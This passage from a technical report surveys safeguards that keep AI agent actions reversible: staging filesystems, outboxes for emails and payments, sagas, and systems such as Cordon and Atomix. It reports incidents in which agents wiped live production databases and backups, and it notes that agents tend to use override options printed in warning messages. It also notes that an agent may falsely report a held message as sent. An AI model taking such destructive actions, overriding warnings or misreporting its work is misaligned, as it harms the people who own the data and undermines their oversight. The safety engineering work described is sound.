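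Quarantine depends on somebody reviewing what is in it. An item that nobody reviews is still deleted, only later, and an invoice in an email quarantine may expire before the recipient knows it was sent. PyPI (2025) reports that its one full-time safety engineer, helped by volunteers, handled 66% of more than 2,000 malware reports within 4 hours and 92% within a day, which is fast but still left about 160 waiting longer. An agent that removes 500 files a day would fill a 30-day quarantine with 15,000 items, and hardly anyone would read through them.

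Items are easier to review when they are grouped by task and shown with the reason for each removal. The Python packaging standard has a field for the reason, although PyPI (2025) said it did not yet show reasons to users. The service also has to notify the right person. The office manager might have approved all six deletions because the two drafts looked like duplicates to her. Only her colleague knew that they were not, so the service should have notified him.

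## Working in a staging area and merging the result

Quarantine only protects files that the agent deletes. The office manager's agent also moved forty files and overwrote an index while her colleagues were using the same folder. With a staging area, the agent would have made all these changes in a working copy, and the real folder would have stayed as it was until someone committed the result. Copying a large folder in full takes time and disk space, so many staging systems use copy-on-write instead.

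### How copy-on-write works

Suppose a folder holds budget.csv, index.txt and draft.txt. When the agent starts, the staging system keeps this folder unchanged as the base and creates an empty private layer on top of it. When the agent opens a file, the system looks in the private layer first and then in the base.

The agent reads budget.csv and gets the base's version, since the private layer has no file by that name. It then edits index.txt. On the first write, the system copies the file into the private layer and makes the change there, and every later read returns that copy. When the agent deletes draft.txt, the system can't change the base, so it writes a small deletion marker, or tombstone, in the private layer. A lookup that finds the marker reports that the file doesn't exist. Without the marker, the lookup would still find the file in the base. Finally, the agent writes a new file,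 summary.txt.

| File | In the base | In the private layer | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| budget.csv | Original | Nothing | Original |
| index.txt | Old text | New text | New text |
| draft.txt | Original | Deletion marker | No file |
| summary.txt | Nothing | New file | New file |

The system aborts by discarding the private layer and commits by applying the layer's contents to the base. The layer also serves as a list of everything the agent changed, which a reviewer can read before deciding whether to commit.

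### Fork, explore, commit

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a copy-on-write filesystem for agents that try several solutions at once. A programming agent might work on three fixes for the same bug and keep the first that passes the tests.

The job begins with a fork that creates one branch per attempt. Each branch is an empty private layer over the same parent, which is read-only while branches exist. During the explore phase, each attempt runs in its own branch, isolated from the others. When one succeeds, BranchFS commits its branch by collecting the changed files and deletion markers, applying the deletions to the parent, copying the changed files across and raising the parent's version counter. The new counter value invalidates the remaining branches, because they started from an earlier version of the parent. A failed attempt aborts, which removes its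 layer and leaves the parent and the other branches unchanged. A branch can also fork branches of its own, each of which commits only to its immediate parent.

On a machine with 8 GB of memory, BranchFS created a branch in 292 to 317 microseconds (millionths of a second), whether the base held 100 files or 10,000. Committing a 1 KB change took 317 microseconds and a 1 MB change took 2.1 milliseconds, so the time depends on how much the agent changed. Reading is slower because every request passes through the BranchFS program. It read a large file at 19% of the disk's normal speed, or 82% with a shortcut for unmodified files. Wang and Zheng consider this fast enough, since an agent typically waits 0.1 to 10 seconds for each reply from its model.

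Freezing the parent prevents conflicts, but it also stops everyone else from working in it, so it suits a ten-minute job on a programmer's own project but not a shared office folder. BranchFS can't yet combine branches, so under the first-commit-wins rule, if one branch fixes the login page and another fixes the search page, only one fix survives, even though they touch different files. The first branch to finish may not be the best, so the Python library that accompanies BranchFS can also run every attempt, score the results and commit the highest-scoring one.

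BranchFS covers only files. It doesn't undo network traffic, and the new Linux system call designed to manage running programs was still a proposal when the paper appeared. A symbolic link that points to a full path outside the branch leads to the real file, so an agent that writes through it would change the original while appearing to work in staging, much as the deletion through 614 junctions reached live files from a test copy.

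### What each system saves

Programmers have long used Git for staging. A Git worktree is a second working folder attached to the same repository, in which an agent can edit and commit to a separate branch. It starts with the files a programmer has told Git to track, but lacks untracked files, which often include local settings, downloaded packages and data. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, point out that a worktree also duplicates every tracked file, whether or not the agent will change it, and that Git suits text better than large binary files.

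None of this preserves the state of a running program. Suppose an agent has loaded a sales table into a Python session and then deletes half the rows in both the session and the file. Restoring the file leaves the session with the shortened table, and the agent's next save may write it back to the file. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves files and process memory together to prevent such mismatches. After the agent completes an action, DeltaBox freezes the current private layer and puts a new one on top. It also makes a paused duplicate of the agent's process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes it. To go back, DeltaBox switches to the older stack of layers and starts a new process from the paused one.

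DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds on average to save, while the agent is waiting for its model. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 milliseconds if the system has discarded the paused process and has to load its memory from disk. In the same tests, E2B, a sandbox that snapshots a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer), took about 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 seconds to restore. Copying the files back and repeating all the agent's earlier commands took 14.2 seconds. DeltaBox is faster because little changes between steps, on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files.

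DeltaBox depends on a modified filesystem module in the operating system, which many workplaces won't allow. TimeTravelContainer avoids this by running programs on an imitation of the Linux kernel that is itself an ordinary program. It can therefore duplicate everything in a container (an isolated environment for running software), including processes, memory, files and internal network connections, without administrator rights. Guo and colleagues tested it on chip-design software that takes a long time to load. Saving and reopening a session took 86.5 seconds for one design and 185.7 seconds for a larger one, while duplicating the running session took 1.03 and 3.01 seconds.

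Sharing memory saved less as the copies diverged. Immediately after the fork, six copies of the larger design needed 72% less memory than separate sessions, but 34% less after each had run some edits and checks. With two copies the saving fell to 24%, below the abstract's range of 31% to 72%.

| Method | Tracked files | Untracked files | Processes and memory | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
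| Git worktree | Yes | No | No | 0.1 to 1 second |
| BranchFS | Yes | Yes | No | About 0.0003 seconds to fork |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes, within the task's repository | Yes | 0.011 seconds to save, 0.002 to restore |
| TimeTravelContainer | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 to 3 seconds to fork |

These times give only a rough idea of scale, because they come from different machines and jobs, and Dong and colleagues supplied the one for worktrees. A slower method may be good enough. If the aim is to protect someone's files, the agent can usually restart after an abort, and losing its memory delays it by a few minutes. Saving the contents of memory is useful when a program takes long to load or holds unsaved work. It also helps systems that backtrack constantly, such as the search and training jobs for which Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox.

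DeltaBox and TimeTravelContainer can return to an earlier state inside the sandbox with little overhead. Neither paper describes how to carry the chosen branch's changes back to a user's own files, the step at which the agent's mistakes would affect those files. DeltaBox's saved state also omits some data, including files outside the task's repository and anything the agent has written to a remote database.

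### Cordon's rollback trial

Chen and colleagues give more attention to merging changes back into the real workspace. Their system, Cordon, keeps a "shadow" filesystem in which each round of the agent's work has its own manifest and folder of changed files. The manifest covers only the files changed in that round, and links each one's path in the real workspace to a staged copy or a deletion marker. When the agent requests a file, Cordon checks the manifests in order, so only the agent sees its changes.

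Typed commands are harder to stage, because the programs an agent starts aren't written to use manifests. Cordon copies the real workspace into a temporary folder, adds the staged changes and runs the command there. It then looks for files that the command created, modified or deleted, or whose permissions it changed, and adds them to the stage. Larger workspaces take longer to copy, so Cordon leaves out some busy folders, including Git's own records and the folder where JavaScript projects keep downloaded packages. It would probably miss any changes a command made to those folders.

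Chen and colleagues tested Cordon's undo on five scripted failures, with no language model involved. Each script ran a bad step, rolled it back and checked whether the job could continue. They compared Cordon with three ways of undoing changes in Git, with 15 runs for each method.

| Method | Median differences left | Runs that could resume | Median time for the rollback alone |
|---|---|---|---|
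| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 | 4.17 ms |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 | 10.99 ms |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 | 12.27 ms |
| Git reset plus clean | 0 | 12 of 15 | 21.74 ms |

Git's restore and reset commands return tracked files to a saved version. They left 73 differences, mainly because the failed steps had created files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command, which deletes untracked files, removed these files in most cases. This still didn't work when the failed step had changed a file's permissions. For an ordinary file, Git records whether it is executable but not who may read it, so it can't restore owner-only access to a key file.

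Chen and colleagues chose both the failures and the methods compared with Cordon. A plain Git reset isn't meant to remove untracked files, so reset plus clean is the fairer comparison, and it failed in only three runs. Cordon was also slower, taking 179 milliseconds for the failed step, rollback and check, compared with 111 for reset plus clean, because it does most of its bookkeeping before anything goes wrong. The trial leaves out a more serious problem with cleaning up through Git, which is that the clean command doesn't distinguish between untracked files made by a person and those made by the agent, so it may permanently delete the person's notes along with the agent's leftovers.

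### What a commit has to check

The real files may change while the agent works in staging. If a colleague edits index.txt at eleven and the agent's version replaces it at noon, her edit disappears. BranchFS prevents this by freezing the parent. A system that lets people keep editing the real files has to record a checksum or version number for each file at the start and compare it with the current one just before the commit.

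The comparison should include files that the agent only read. Suppose it wrote summary.txt from the figures in budget.csv, and someone has since corrected the budget. The agent and that person edited different files, but the summary is now wrong.

If the base has changed, the system can stop or try to merge. Git's usual method is a three-way merge, which compares both new versions with the one they started from and combines edits that don't overlap. When edits overlap, a person has to choose. Even a merge without conflicts can produce a broken result. For example, if the agent renames a function and a programmer adds a call to the old name elsewhere, Git combines the two changes and the program fails. Tests therefore have to run again on the merged result, even if they passed on the agent's copy.

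Staged files can also change between approval and commit, for example when a background program started by the agent is still writing. Approval should therefore apply to the files' exact contents. Before a commit, Cordon writes a manifest listing the staged changes, the deletions and a token from the validation step. Cordon applies the changes only if the manifest still matches the staged files.

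The commit has to be atomic, meaning that either all of the changes take effect or none do. An operating system can usually replace a single file in one step, but not forty, so a crash after the twentieth leaves a mixture of old and new files. One solution is to build a complete new version of the folder beside the old one and then switch a single link from old to new, which many websites do when they publish an update. Another is to write down the whole plan first, as Cordon does in a manifest. If Cordon crashes during a commit, it uses the manifest to finish the job if the files still match the plan and to roll back if they don't. If it crashes while a command is running, it requires manual review, because it can't determine how far the command got. Wang and Zheng describe BranchFS commits as atomic, but their evaluation measures speed and doesn't test a crash during a commit.

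### Reading a large difference

A commit step only helps if somebody notices what is wrong with the changes. At 20 seconds per file, a reviewer would need three hours and twenty minutes to check 600 changed files. Few people would read carefully for that long, so approval can become a formality.

When a staged copy differs greatly from the original, many of the changes are often repetitive. Installing packages with one command may add thousands of files, but the reviewer only needs a short list of package names and versions, and a trusted program can install them afresh after approval. Moved files are easier to check if the software shows each as one move, with its old and new paths, rather than as a deletion and an unrelated new file. The software should compile the list of changes by comparing the files themselves, because an agent's summary of its own work may omit a change it made by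 mistake.

Automatic rules can catch some large mistakes. In one of Chen and colleagues' test cases, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder where it had permission to work, so a sandbox would not have blocked it. Cordon aborted the whole batch because the number of staged deletions exceeded its policy's limit. Such a limit wouldn't have saved the two drafts in the office manager's folder, because six deletions are unlikely to exceed any sensible threshold. To protect those drafts, the software would have to list deletions first, with each file's owner and last edit.

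Smaller commits help the manager more than better displays do. An agent that reorganises one subfolder at a time gives her five short lists to review instead of one long one. However, she may approve the first three and reject the fourth, which leaves the folder half reorganised.

### Branches and test copies of databases

Databases need their own form of staging because their contents change constantly and their files on disk are usable only as a consistent set. Some hosting services, such as Neon for Postgres databases, offer branches, which start as copy-on-write copies of the whole database. A branch is therefore quick to create even when the database is large, and the agent can alter or delete anything in it without changing the original.

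Merging a database branch is harder than merging files. Suppose a shop creates a branch of its database at nine, and the agent adds a column for delivery notes and corrects 200 addresses there. By noon, customers have placed 80 new orders in the real database, and replacing it with the branch would erase those orders. Developers instead write a migration, a script that changes the database's structure, try it on the branch and then run it on the real database. The address corrections need a script too, and it should change a row only if the row still contains the address the agent saw.

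A branch of a real database also contains real customers' details. A separate test database with invented records avoids exposing those details but may hide problems. A migration that requires every customer to have a different email address will pass on ten invented customers but fail on the real table if two people share an address.

Some tools create test databases automatically. When a developer prepares a migration, Prisma, a widely used database toolkit for JavaScript and TypeScript, resets what it calls a shadow database and replays all the earlier migrations in it. It then compares the result with the developer's working database to find unexpected changes. Hosting services often don't let Prisma create the shadow database, so the developer has to supply the address of one. According to Prisma, the tool wipes whatever database is at that address at the start of each run, without asking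 for confirmation.

### When staging reaches the real system

In late July 2026 an agent supplied the wrong address. A developer had connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website, hosted by the company Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report whose title quotes the agent's admission that it had destroyed the database, reconstructs what happened:

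1. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. It gave the live database's address as the shadow database.
2. Prisma treated the live database as disposable and cleared it.
3. Prisma began to rebuild the tables from the project's folder of migrations, which was out of date. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, didn't come back even in empty form, because the old migrations had never included them.
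4. A few minutes later, the agent announced that it had to stop and check for damage, and then told the developer what it had done.

The reset affected all 22 tables, which held user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. In a short Reddit post, partly reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer complained that the agent wiped the database within ten minutes and that older models had never done so on the same project. According to the summary in *Incident 1676*, most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt. Antipov reports that some of it came from backups and some from other sources.

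The staging mechanism the agent was using caused the damage. Antipov recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and human confirmation before commands such as `prisma migrate`. Confirmation might not have helped here, because the command's name sounds like a harmless comparison and the only sign of danger was a long address after one of its options. Read-only access would have stopped the wipe whatever address the agent typed.

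People also make this mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on the support forum of the hosting company Railway, a user describes running the same command with the same wrong address and losing every table, with no automatic backups. In *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB*, another Railway user describes setting up a demonstration database in April 2026, copying what looked like its address, and five minutes later resetting the database at that address, which was the production database. The user planned to rebuild the records from tax filings and the payment company's history if Railway had no copy.

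Settings files can mislead an agent in the same way. Prisma describes a request to add one field that ended with 87 dropped tables, because the project's settings pointed to the production database and the tool did not check for this. It adds that when a warning blocks an automated run, the error message names the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task is likely to use it. Fortune (2026) reports a similar confusion when an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was updating a website with Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the live site and a database holding years of course data.

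Calling an environment "staging" doesn't restrict what an agent can reach from it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups had been asked to fix a minor problem in the staging environment, according to Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. A test copy of an online shop can charge real cards if it still holds the live payment key. The staged process should therefore have its own credentials, which production systems reject, and ideally no network route to production. A separate program with different credentials can then run the approved migration.

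Prisma's documentation warns developers not to use the same address for the main and shadow databases. A program could compare the two addresses, but it would miss cases where different addresses lead to the same database. It is safer to put a marker inside every disposable database and have the reset command run only if it finds one. The command would then leave a production database without the marker intact, even if someone gave it the wrong address. If the team later turns a disposable database into the production one, it has to remove the marker.

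## Holding back messages, payments and other outside effects

A marker can protect a production database from a mistaken reset, but no similar safeguard can recall a sent email. If the office manager's agent emails its summary from a staging area and she then aborts the job, every file returns to its earlier state but the email stays in eight inboxes. A snapshot can restore only what the system itself stores, and a sent message or a bank transfer is in someone else's system. The software can hold such an effect back until someone has checked the work behind it, or let it happen and compensate if the work turns out to be wrong. Most agents that deal with the outside world need both methods.

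### The output-commit problem

Engineers first met this problem when they designed programs to survive crashes. A program that runs for days saves a snapshot now and then, and after a crash it restarts from the latest one. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) uses the term "outside world" for everything that can't roll back along with the program. One of its examples is a printer, which can't erase a character it has printed.

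Suppose a purchasing program saves a snapshot at 10:00, orders 50 chairs at 10:05 and crashes at 10:06. It restarts from the 10:00 snapshot with no record of the order, so it may order another 50 chairs, or desks if the stock figures have changed. The output-commit problem is how to ensure, before a program sends any output, that it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later.

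One solution is to take another snapshot at 10:05, just before the order goes out. Another is to log everything that could have turned out differently, such as each incoming message, so that the program can restart from 10:00 and repeat its steps exactly. An agent's log would have to include every reply from its language model, because the same prompt can produce different text each time. The program also has to save outside input before using it, since a supplier may not quote the same price again. These measures either delay outgoing messages or slow the program down.

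Agents make the problem harder because a person may roll back their work for being wrong. After a crash, a program that ordered chairs only needs a record of the order, because the decision to buy them isn't in doubt. But even a perfect record of the state behind an agent's order doesn't make the order correct, so the order has to wait until someone has checked that state and decided to keep it.

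### How an outbox works

Many people already use a simple outbox. Gmail's "undo send" button works because Gmail waits for up to 30 seconds before it sends a message. An agent's outbox waits for a decision on the whole task instead. The office manager's summary email would go through it as follows:

1. The agent calls the email tool. An adapter, a small program that sits between the agent and the tool, intercepts the call and records the message and its recipients.
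2. The adapter holds the call, so nothing reaches the mail server.
3. It gives the agent a placeholder reply, which states that the message is in the queue. The agent carries on with the job.
4. At the end of the task, the manager or a checking program reviews the staged files and the waiting message together.
5. If she commits the task, the outbox sends the message once and records that it has done so. If she aborts, the outbox discards it.

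In Cordon, each outbox entry also records which earlier results the message draws on and whether the agent has the approval it needs. The record of earlier results matters when a reviewer accepts only part of a job. If the manager approves the forty moves but rejects the six deletions, an email announcing the deletions is wrong, and the outbox should hold it until the agent rewrites it.

The outbox might still send a payment and crash before recording it, so that the payment looks unsent after a restart. An idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request, prevents a duplicate payment if the receiving service supports it. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns that result without acting again. The sender has to reuse the key when it retries a payment and create a new one for a different payment, even if the amount and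 recipient are the same. The service won't recognize a repeat if an agent restored to an earlier point makes the request again under a new key.

Ordinary email has no reliable equivalent. After a crash, Cordon therefore leaves waiting effects in the queue and keeps cancelled ones cancelled. It resends a dispatched effect only if its idempotency records show that the first attempt didn't complete. If it can't tell, it marks the effect for a person to investigate or compensate. This caution suits payments, since a missing payment is usually easier to fix than a duplicate. It doesn't suit fire alarms, because a missed alarm is worse than a repeated one.

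Chen and colleagues list the waiting effects in the same commit manifest as the staged files, but Cordon releases each effect separately and tracks it. After releasing an effect, Cordon can only record what happened and help compensate for it.

### Undoing the steps of a saga

In some jobs, an agent can't hold back every outside effect until the end. If an agent booking a trip waits to reserve the hotel until it has found a flight and a car, the room may be gone.

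Database designers faced a similar difficulty with transactions that ran for hours, because these held the records they were using and delayed other users' shorter transactions. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every step of the saga completes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that did.

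The compensating steps normally run in reverse order, as Golem's programming guide *Saga-Pattern Transactions (MoonBit)* describes. Later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent books a hotel and then adds an airport transfer to the booking, it should cancel the transfer first, because it may not be able to do so once the hotel booking is gone.

Other people can see and act on a saga's early steps before the saga finishes. For example, the hotel may turn away another guest while the agent looks for a flight, and cancelling the room later doesn't bring that guest back. An undo step can also fail, such as if the hotel's booking system is down or the deadline for free cancellation has passed.

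Sometimes designers know in advance that an undo step can't restore the earlier state. Oxide, which makes servers, gives an example from its software for deleting a virtual disk. One step marks the disk as destroyed. If the saga then fails, the undo step marks the disk as faulty instead of restoring its old status, because other steps may already have made it unusable. If the old status were restored, people would try to use the disk.

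A saga can also need undoing even though it finished without error, as when it books a trip for the wrong week. Korth and colleagues designed their compensating transactions to undo transactions that the system had no reason to reject but that people later found to be mistakes.

### Atomix's travel booking

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) describes a system that holds back some effects and compensates for others. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The programmer who writes each tool's adapter assigns the tool to an effect class, which determines how Atomix handles calls to that tool. The table shows three of the four steps, plus an itinerary file to illustrate the remaining main class.

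| Step | Effect class | When the agent makes the call | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Reversible | Atomix reserves it at once | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Hotel | Reversible with cost | Atomix reserves it at once | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it and the traveller pays a fee |
| Itinerary file | Bufferable | Atomix stages the change | Atomix writes the file | Atomix discards the change |
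| Confirmation email | Irreversible | Atomix holds the call | Atomix sends the email | Atomix discards the email |

The agent gets real confirmations for its reservations but placeholder replies for the file and the email. If no flight is available, Atomix cancels the agent's existing reservations in reverse order, and the traveller never receives a trip confirmation.

Mohammadi and colleagues classify a refundable purchase as reversible with cost and a bank transfer as irreversible. They add an optional class for services that accept idempotency keys, which let the software safely repeat a request to find out what happened. Some payment services belong to this class. Whoever writes the adapter therefore has to know the terms of each service.

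When Atomix aborts a transaction, it labels each effect to show whether the undo worked, whether an irreversible effect had already escaped, or whether something still needs attention. Mohammadi and colleagues tested these labels by making undo steps fail on purpose. At the highest failure rate, 43 of 600 transactions left something behind, and Atomix reported every one correctly. In a separate run with the labelling switched off, it reported 36 incomplete undos as clean. The labels don't fix a failed undo, but a person can use them to see where to follow up, for example by phoning a hotel to cancel a booking.

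### When a transaction may commit

If several agents work at once, Atomix also has to decide when it is safe to release an email. Another agent may still be changing the booking that the email describes. Atomix numbers the work in order, and each number is called an epoch. Its commit rule uses these symbols:

- T is a transaction, here a group of tool calls.
- r is a resource, such as a file or a hotel booking.
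- R(T) is the set of resources that T has read or may change.
- e(T) is the highest epoch among T's reads and effects.
- frontier(r) is a counter for the resource r. The orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, may raise it to a number n only when every transaction that touches r and has an epoch below n has finished.

T can commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Suppose one agent is changing the dates of a hotel booking in a transaction with epoch 7. A second agent has read the same booking and written an email to the guest, in a transaction with epoch 9. Nobody else is using the guest's email thread, so its frontier can rise to 9. The booking's frontier can't go above 7 until the first agent's transaction finishes, so the email waits. Once that transaction commits, the orchestrator raises the booking's frontier to 9 and the second transaction meets the rule.

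The email still contains the old dates. Atomix detects this with a version check like the one for staged files. The check also covers anything the agent read but didn't change. Changing the dates raised the booking's version number, so Atomix aborts the second transaction, discards the email and has the agent try again with the new dates.

The rule works only if R(T) is complete. Atomix therefore seals a transaction before checking it, and aborts it if a tool later tries to add a read or effect. The orchestrator also has to raise the frontiers correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues made it raise the frontiers too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order. When they stopped it from raising the frontiers at all, all 200 got stuck.

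None of this checks whether the email makes sense. Atomix on its own committed all 22 deliberately invalid transactions, but it blocked all 22 after the researchers added a program to check their content. A human review could happen at the same point, after the ordering checks and before release.

### Tests with failing tools

Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-4.1 customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and made its tool calls fail at random. They counted a task as a clean success if the agent completed it without leaving duplicate or half-undone actions behind. When each call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix achieved clean success on 17 of 30 tasks (57%). Checkpoint replay, which returns the agent to a saved state and runs the steps again, achieved it on 16 (53%), a statistical tie. The six other methods, including sagas and running with no protection, scored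 between 0% and 7%.

Even with no faults, the agent completed only six of ten tasks with Atomix, so Atomix seems to have prevented most of the damage the faults could do. But the 30% fault rate was a stress test, higher than in typical use. When faults came in bursts, at an overall rate of about 12%, the agent completed 60% of tasks without protection and 67% with Atomix. The researchers also built simplified versions of the competing methods, so the scores don't measure the performance of any commercial product.

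Atomix helped most when a tool did its work but the reply got lost. For example, an agent that receives an error after requesting a refund can't tell whether the customer has the money. With only this fault, at a 10% rate, Atomix scored 63%, checkpoint replay 57% and the others between 20% and 43%. Atomix had no clear advantage when the only fault was requests arriving twice.

A second experiment tested whether emails were sent from transactions that later aborted because of problems including tool failures, timeouts and outdated information. It used 500 emails that each method should have stopped and 500 that each should have sent.

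| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method sent all 500 valid emails. Atomix's zero failures out of 500 are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.74%, but the result is unsurprising, since an email that Atomix is holding can't reach anyone. Checkpoint replay matched Atomix on task completion but let out 200 invalid emails, because repeating the steps also repeated the sending. Measuring only task completion would miss these emails.

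Two other methods matched Atomix on safety in this test but needed more code for each tool, about 50 and 30 lines compared with 17 for Atomix. In one of them, try-confirm-cancel, a service makes a provisional reservation and later confirms or cancels it, much as a hotel places a hold on a card before charging it.

The researchers also stopped the program 50 times at each of four points around an effect. This never duplicated the effect, and lost it whenever the program stopped before the tool had acted, but never afterwards. The tests used a single program writing to a small local database, so they don't show how Atomix would behave across several machines, or with a mail server that ignores idempotency keys.

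### Cordon's 45 workflows

Atomix's tests mainly cover tools that fail and agents that interfere with each other. Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on tasks in which every tool works but the combined result is harmful. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is normal, but the summary may contain something derived from the key, which a filter searching for the exact key could miss. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so the check before commit can trace the message back to the logs.

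Cordon was tested on 45 such workflows, built by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. Without protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Adapters modelled on the existing defences stopped it in time in 14 workflows, detected it only after the damage in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45 before it was committed.

These numbers need some caution because Chen and colleagues built the test cases around the risks Cordon targets, and the adapters imitate existing defences instead of running the actual products. Only 18 of the 45 cases, covering two of the five types of risk, involve secrets leaving the system. The others involve changes to sensitive files or mass deletions. Every workflow was also harmful, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 45 too. Cordon probably doesn't do that, since in separate tests on a set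 of harmless τ-bench tasks, the agent completed 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. But those scores don't show how often Cordon asked for unnecessary approvals.

When the testers approved every action, Cordon raised the mean task time by 22.7%, from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks under Cordon took about a quarter less time than unprotected ones, partly because the agent made fewer calls to its model. The difference implies that the wait averaged only 12 or 13 seconds per task. A manager in a meeting would take far longer to respond, so the 22.7% is a poor guide to the delay in a real office.

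### Full database guarantees

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, try to carry over all four classical guarantees of database transactions, known as ACID. Atomicity means that a transaction commits entirely or not at all. Consistency means that the result obeys the database's rules. Isolation keeps transactions that run at the same time from interfering with each other, and durability keeps committed changes safe through a crash.

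Sun and colleagues loosen each guarantee when they restate it for agents. Under their version of atomicity, effects become visible only after the necessary steps and checks succeed. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for any recoverable effects. Their formal definition also requires that no invalid side effects remain. The first version is the realistic one, because no system can ensure this for an email it has already sent.

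The meaning of consistency changes even more. A database can check exactly whether two customers have the same account number. Sun and colleagues instead require the result to fit the task and the evidence. Their system estimates this from programming errors, a model's review of the work and a small language model's confidence in each decision. These signals can catch mistakes, but they don't guarantee that the result fits.

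They tested the system on 104 data analysis tasks. It scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running the same underlying model, but took 22.8 coding steps per task to Claude Code's 9.4. With a stronger model, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. Keeping failed attempts out of the agent's files and memory seems to have helped a good deal, since the score on the environmental tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the researchers removed that separation. The tasks involved only files and analysis, with no emails or payments, so the experiment didn't test the guarantees where they are hardest to keep.

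### What holding back costs

A placeholder reply is enough only if the agent doesn't need the real one. Suppose an agent has to ask a supplier for a price and then place an order. If the outbox holds the question until the end of the task, the answer never comes and the task can't end. Someone has to approve the question separately and release it before the task ends, and aborting the order later won't take it back. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend keeping each transaction as small as possible while including everything that has to succeed or fail together. They expect a transaction to cover one phase of an agent's work, not a whole long job.

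The agent may also mistake the placeholder for a sent message and tell the manager that everyone has received the summary. The placeholder should state plainly that the message hasn't gone out, and the software should correct the agent's final report if the manager aborts the task.

A held message can go out of date. If a manager approves a quotation on Friday evening and the outbox releases it on Monday, the prices may have changed. Approvals should therefore expire. Cordon ties each approval to one action, one destination and a limited period. A version check like Atomix's can detect a changed price if the software can read the system that stores it.

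Some messages lose their value if delayed. A warning that a server is failing may be useless an hour later, and a mistaken warning does little harm. An organization could let its agent send warnings to an internal channel immediately while holding everything addressed to customers.

Even a well-timed release can stop halfway. Atomix sends irreversible effects one after another. If the second keeps failing, Atomix can't take back the first, so it stops and records which effects went out. This makes the order of release important. An agent that pays a supplier and tells a customer that the goods are on their way should make the payment first, so that the customer isn't told something false if either step fails.

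### Calls the outbox doesn't catch

An outbox holds only the calls that someone has classified correctly. When the email tool was misclassified, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails. In another experiment, misclassification let 17 irreversible effects out of 200 escape. Listing too few of the resources a tool touches can be just as bad. When the adapters did this, conflicting changes got through in 66 of 200 trials. Listing too many is safer. It caused no errors, though it can make transactions wait for each other unnecessarily.

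Tools with several effects are easy to misclassify. A calendar tool edits a record that the agent can change back, but many calendars also email every guest when a meeting moves. A tool that reads web pages can send confidential text to a site in the web address it requests. Whoever writes the adapter has to check everything a call sets off, and check again when the service changes.

An agent that can run commands may also bypass the adapter. If it writes a short script that contacts the mail server directly, the message never passes through the outbox. Atomix doesn't claim to control such calls. Cordon runs typed commands without network access by default, and when a tool needs the network, it routes the traffic through a program that allows only listed addresses. Cordon also rejects tools that can't provide a description of their effects, or else records them as outside its protection.

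A simpler safeguard is to give only the outbox the password for the mail account and the key for the payment service. A script written by the agent can still try to contact those services, but it can't send email from the company's account or spend the company's money.

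## Keeping the original records and their history

An outbox only covers effects that haven't happened yet. Once the office manager's agent has overwritten the index, she can get the old text back only if a person or program saved it beforehand. There are several ways to save it, and people who have one kind of record easily assume that it can replace another.

### Four kinds of record

Suppose a shop's database lists a lamp at $40, and at 10:05 an agent changes the price to $45 by mistake. A saved prior value records what the agent is about to replace, here $40. A version history keeps each saved version of an item, so the shop could also go back to last month's price. An append-only log lists events in order, such as "10:05, agent set lamp price to $45". A snapshot holds the whole database at one moment, and a backup is a copy kept for use after a loss.

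| Record | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Saved prior value | One item, as it stood just before one action | Anything the agent changed without saving it first |
| Version history | Any saved version of an item | Items outside the history, and changes between saves |
| Append-only log of events | Any past state, if the log is complete and the starting state survives | Old values, if the log lists only actions |
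| Snapshot or backup | The whole state at one moment | All work since that moment |

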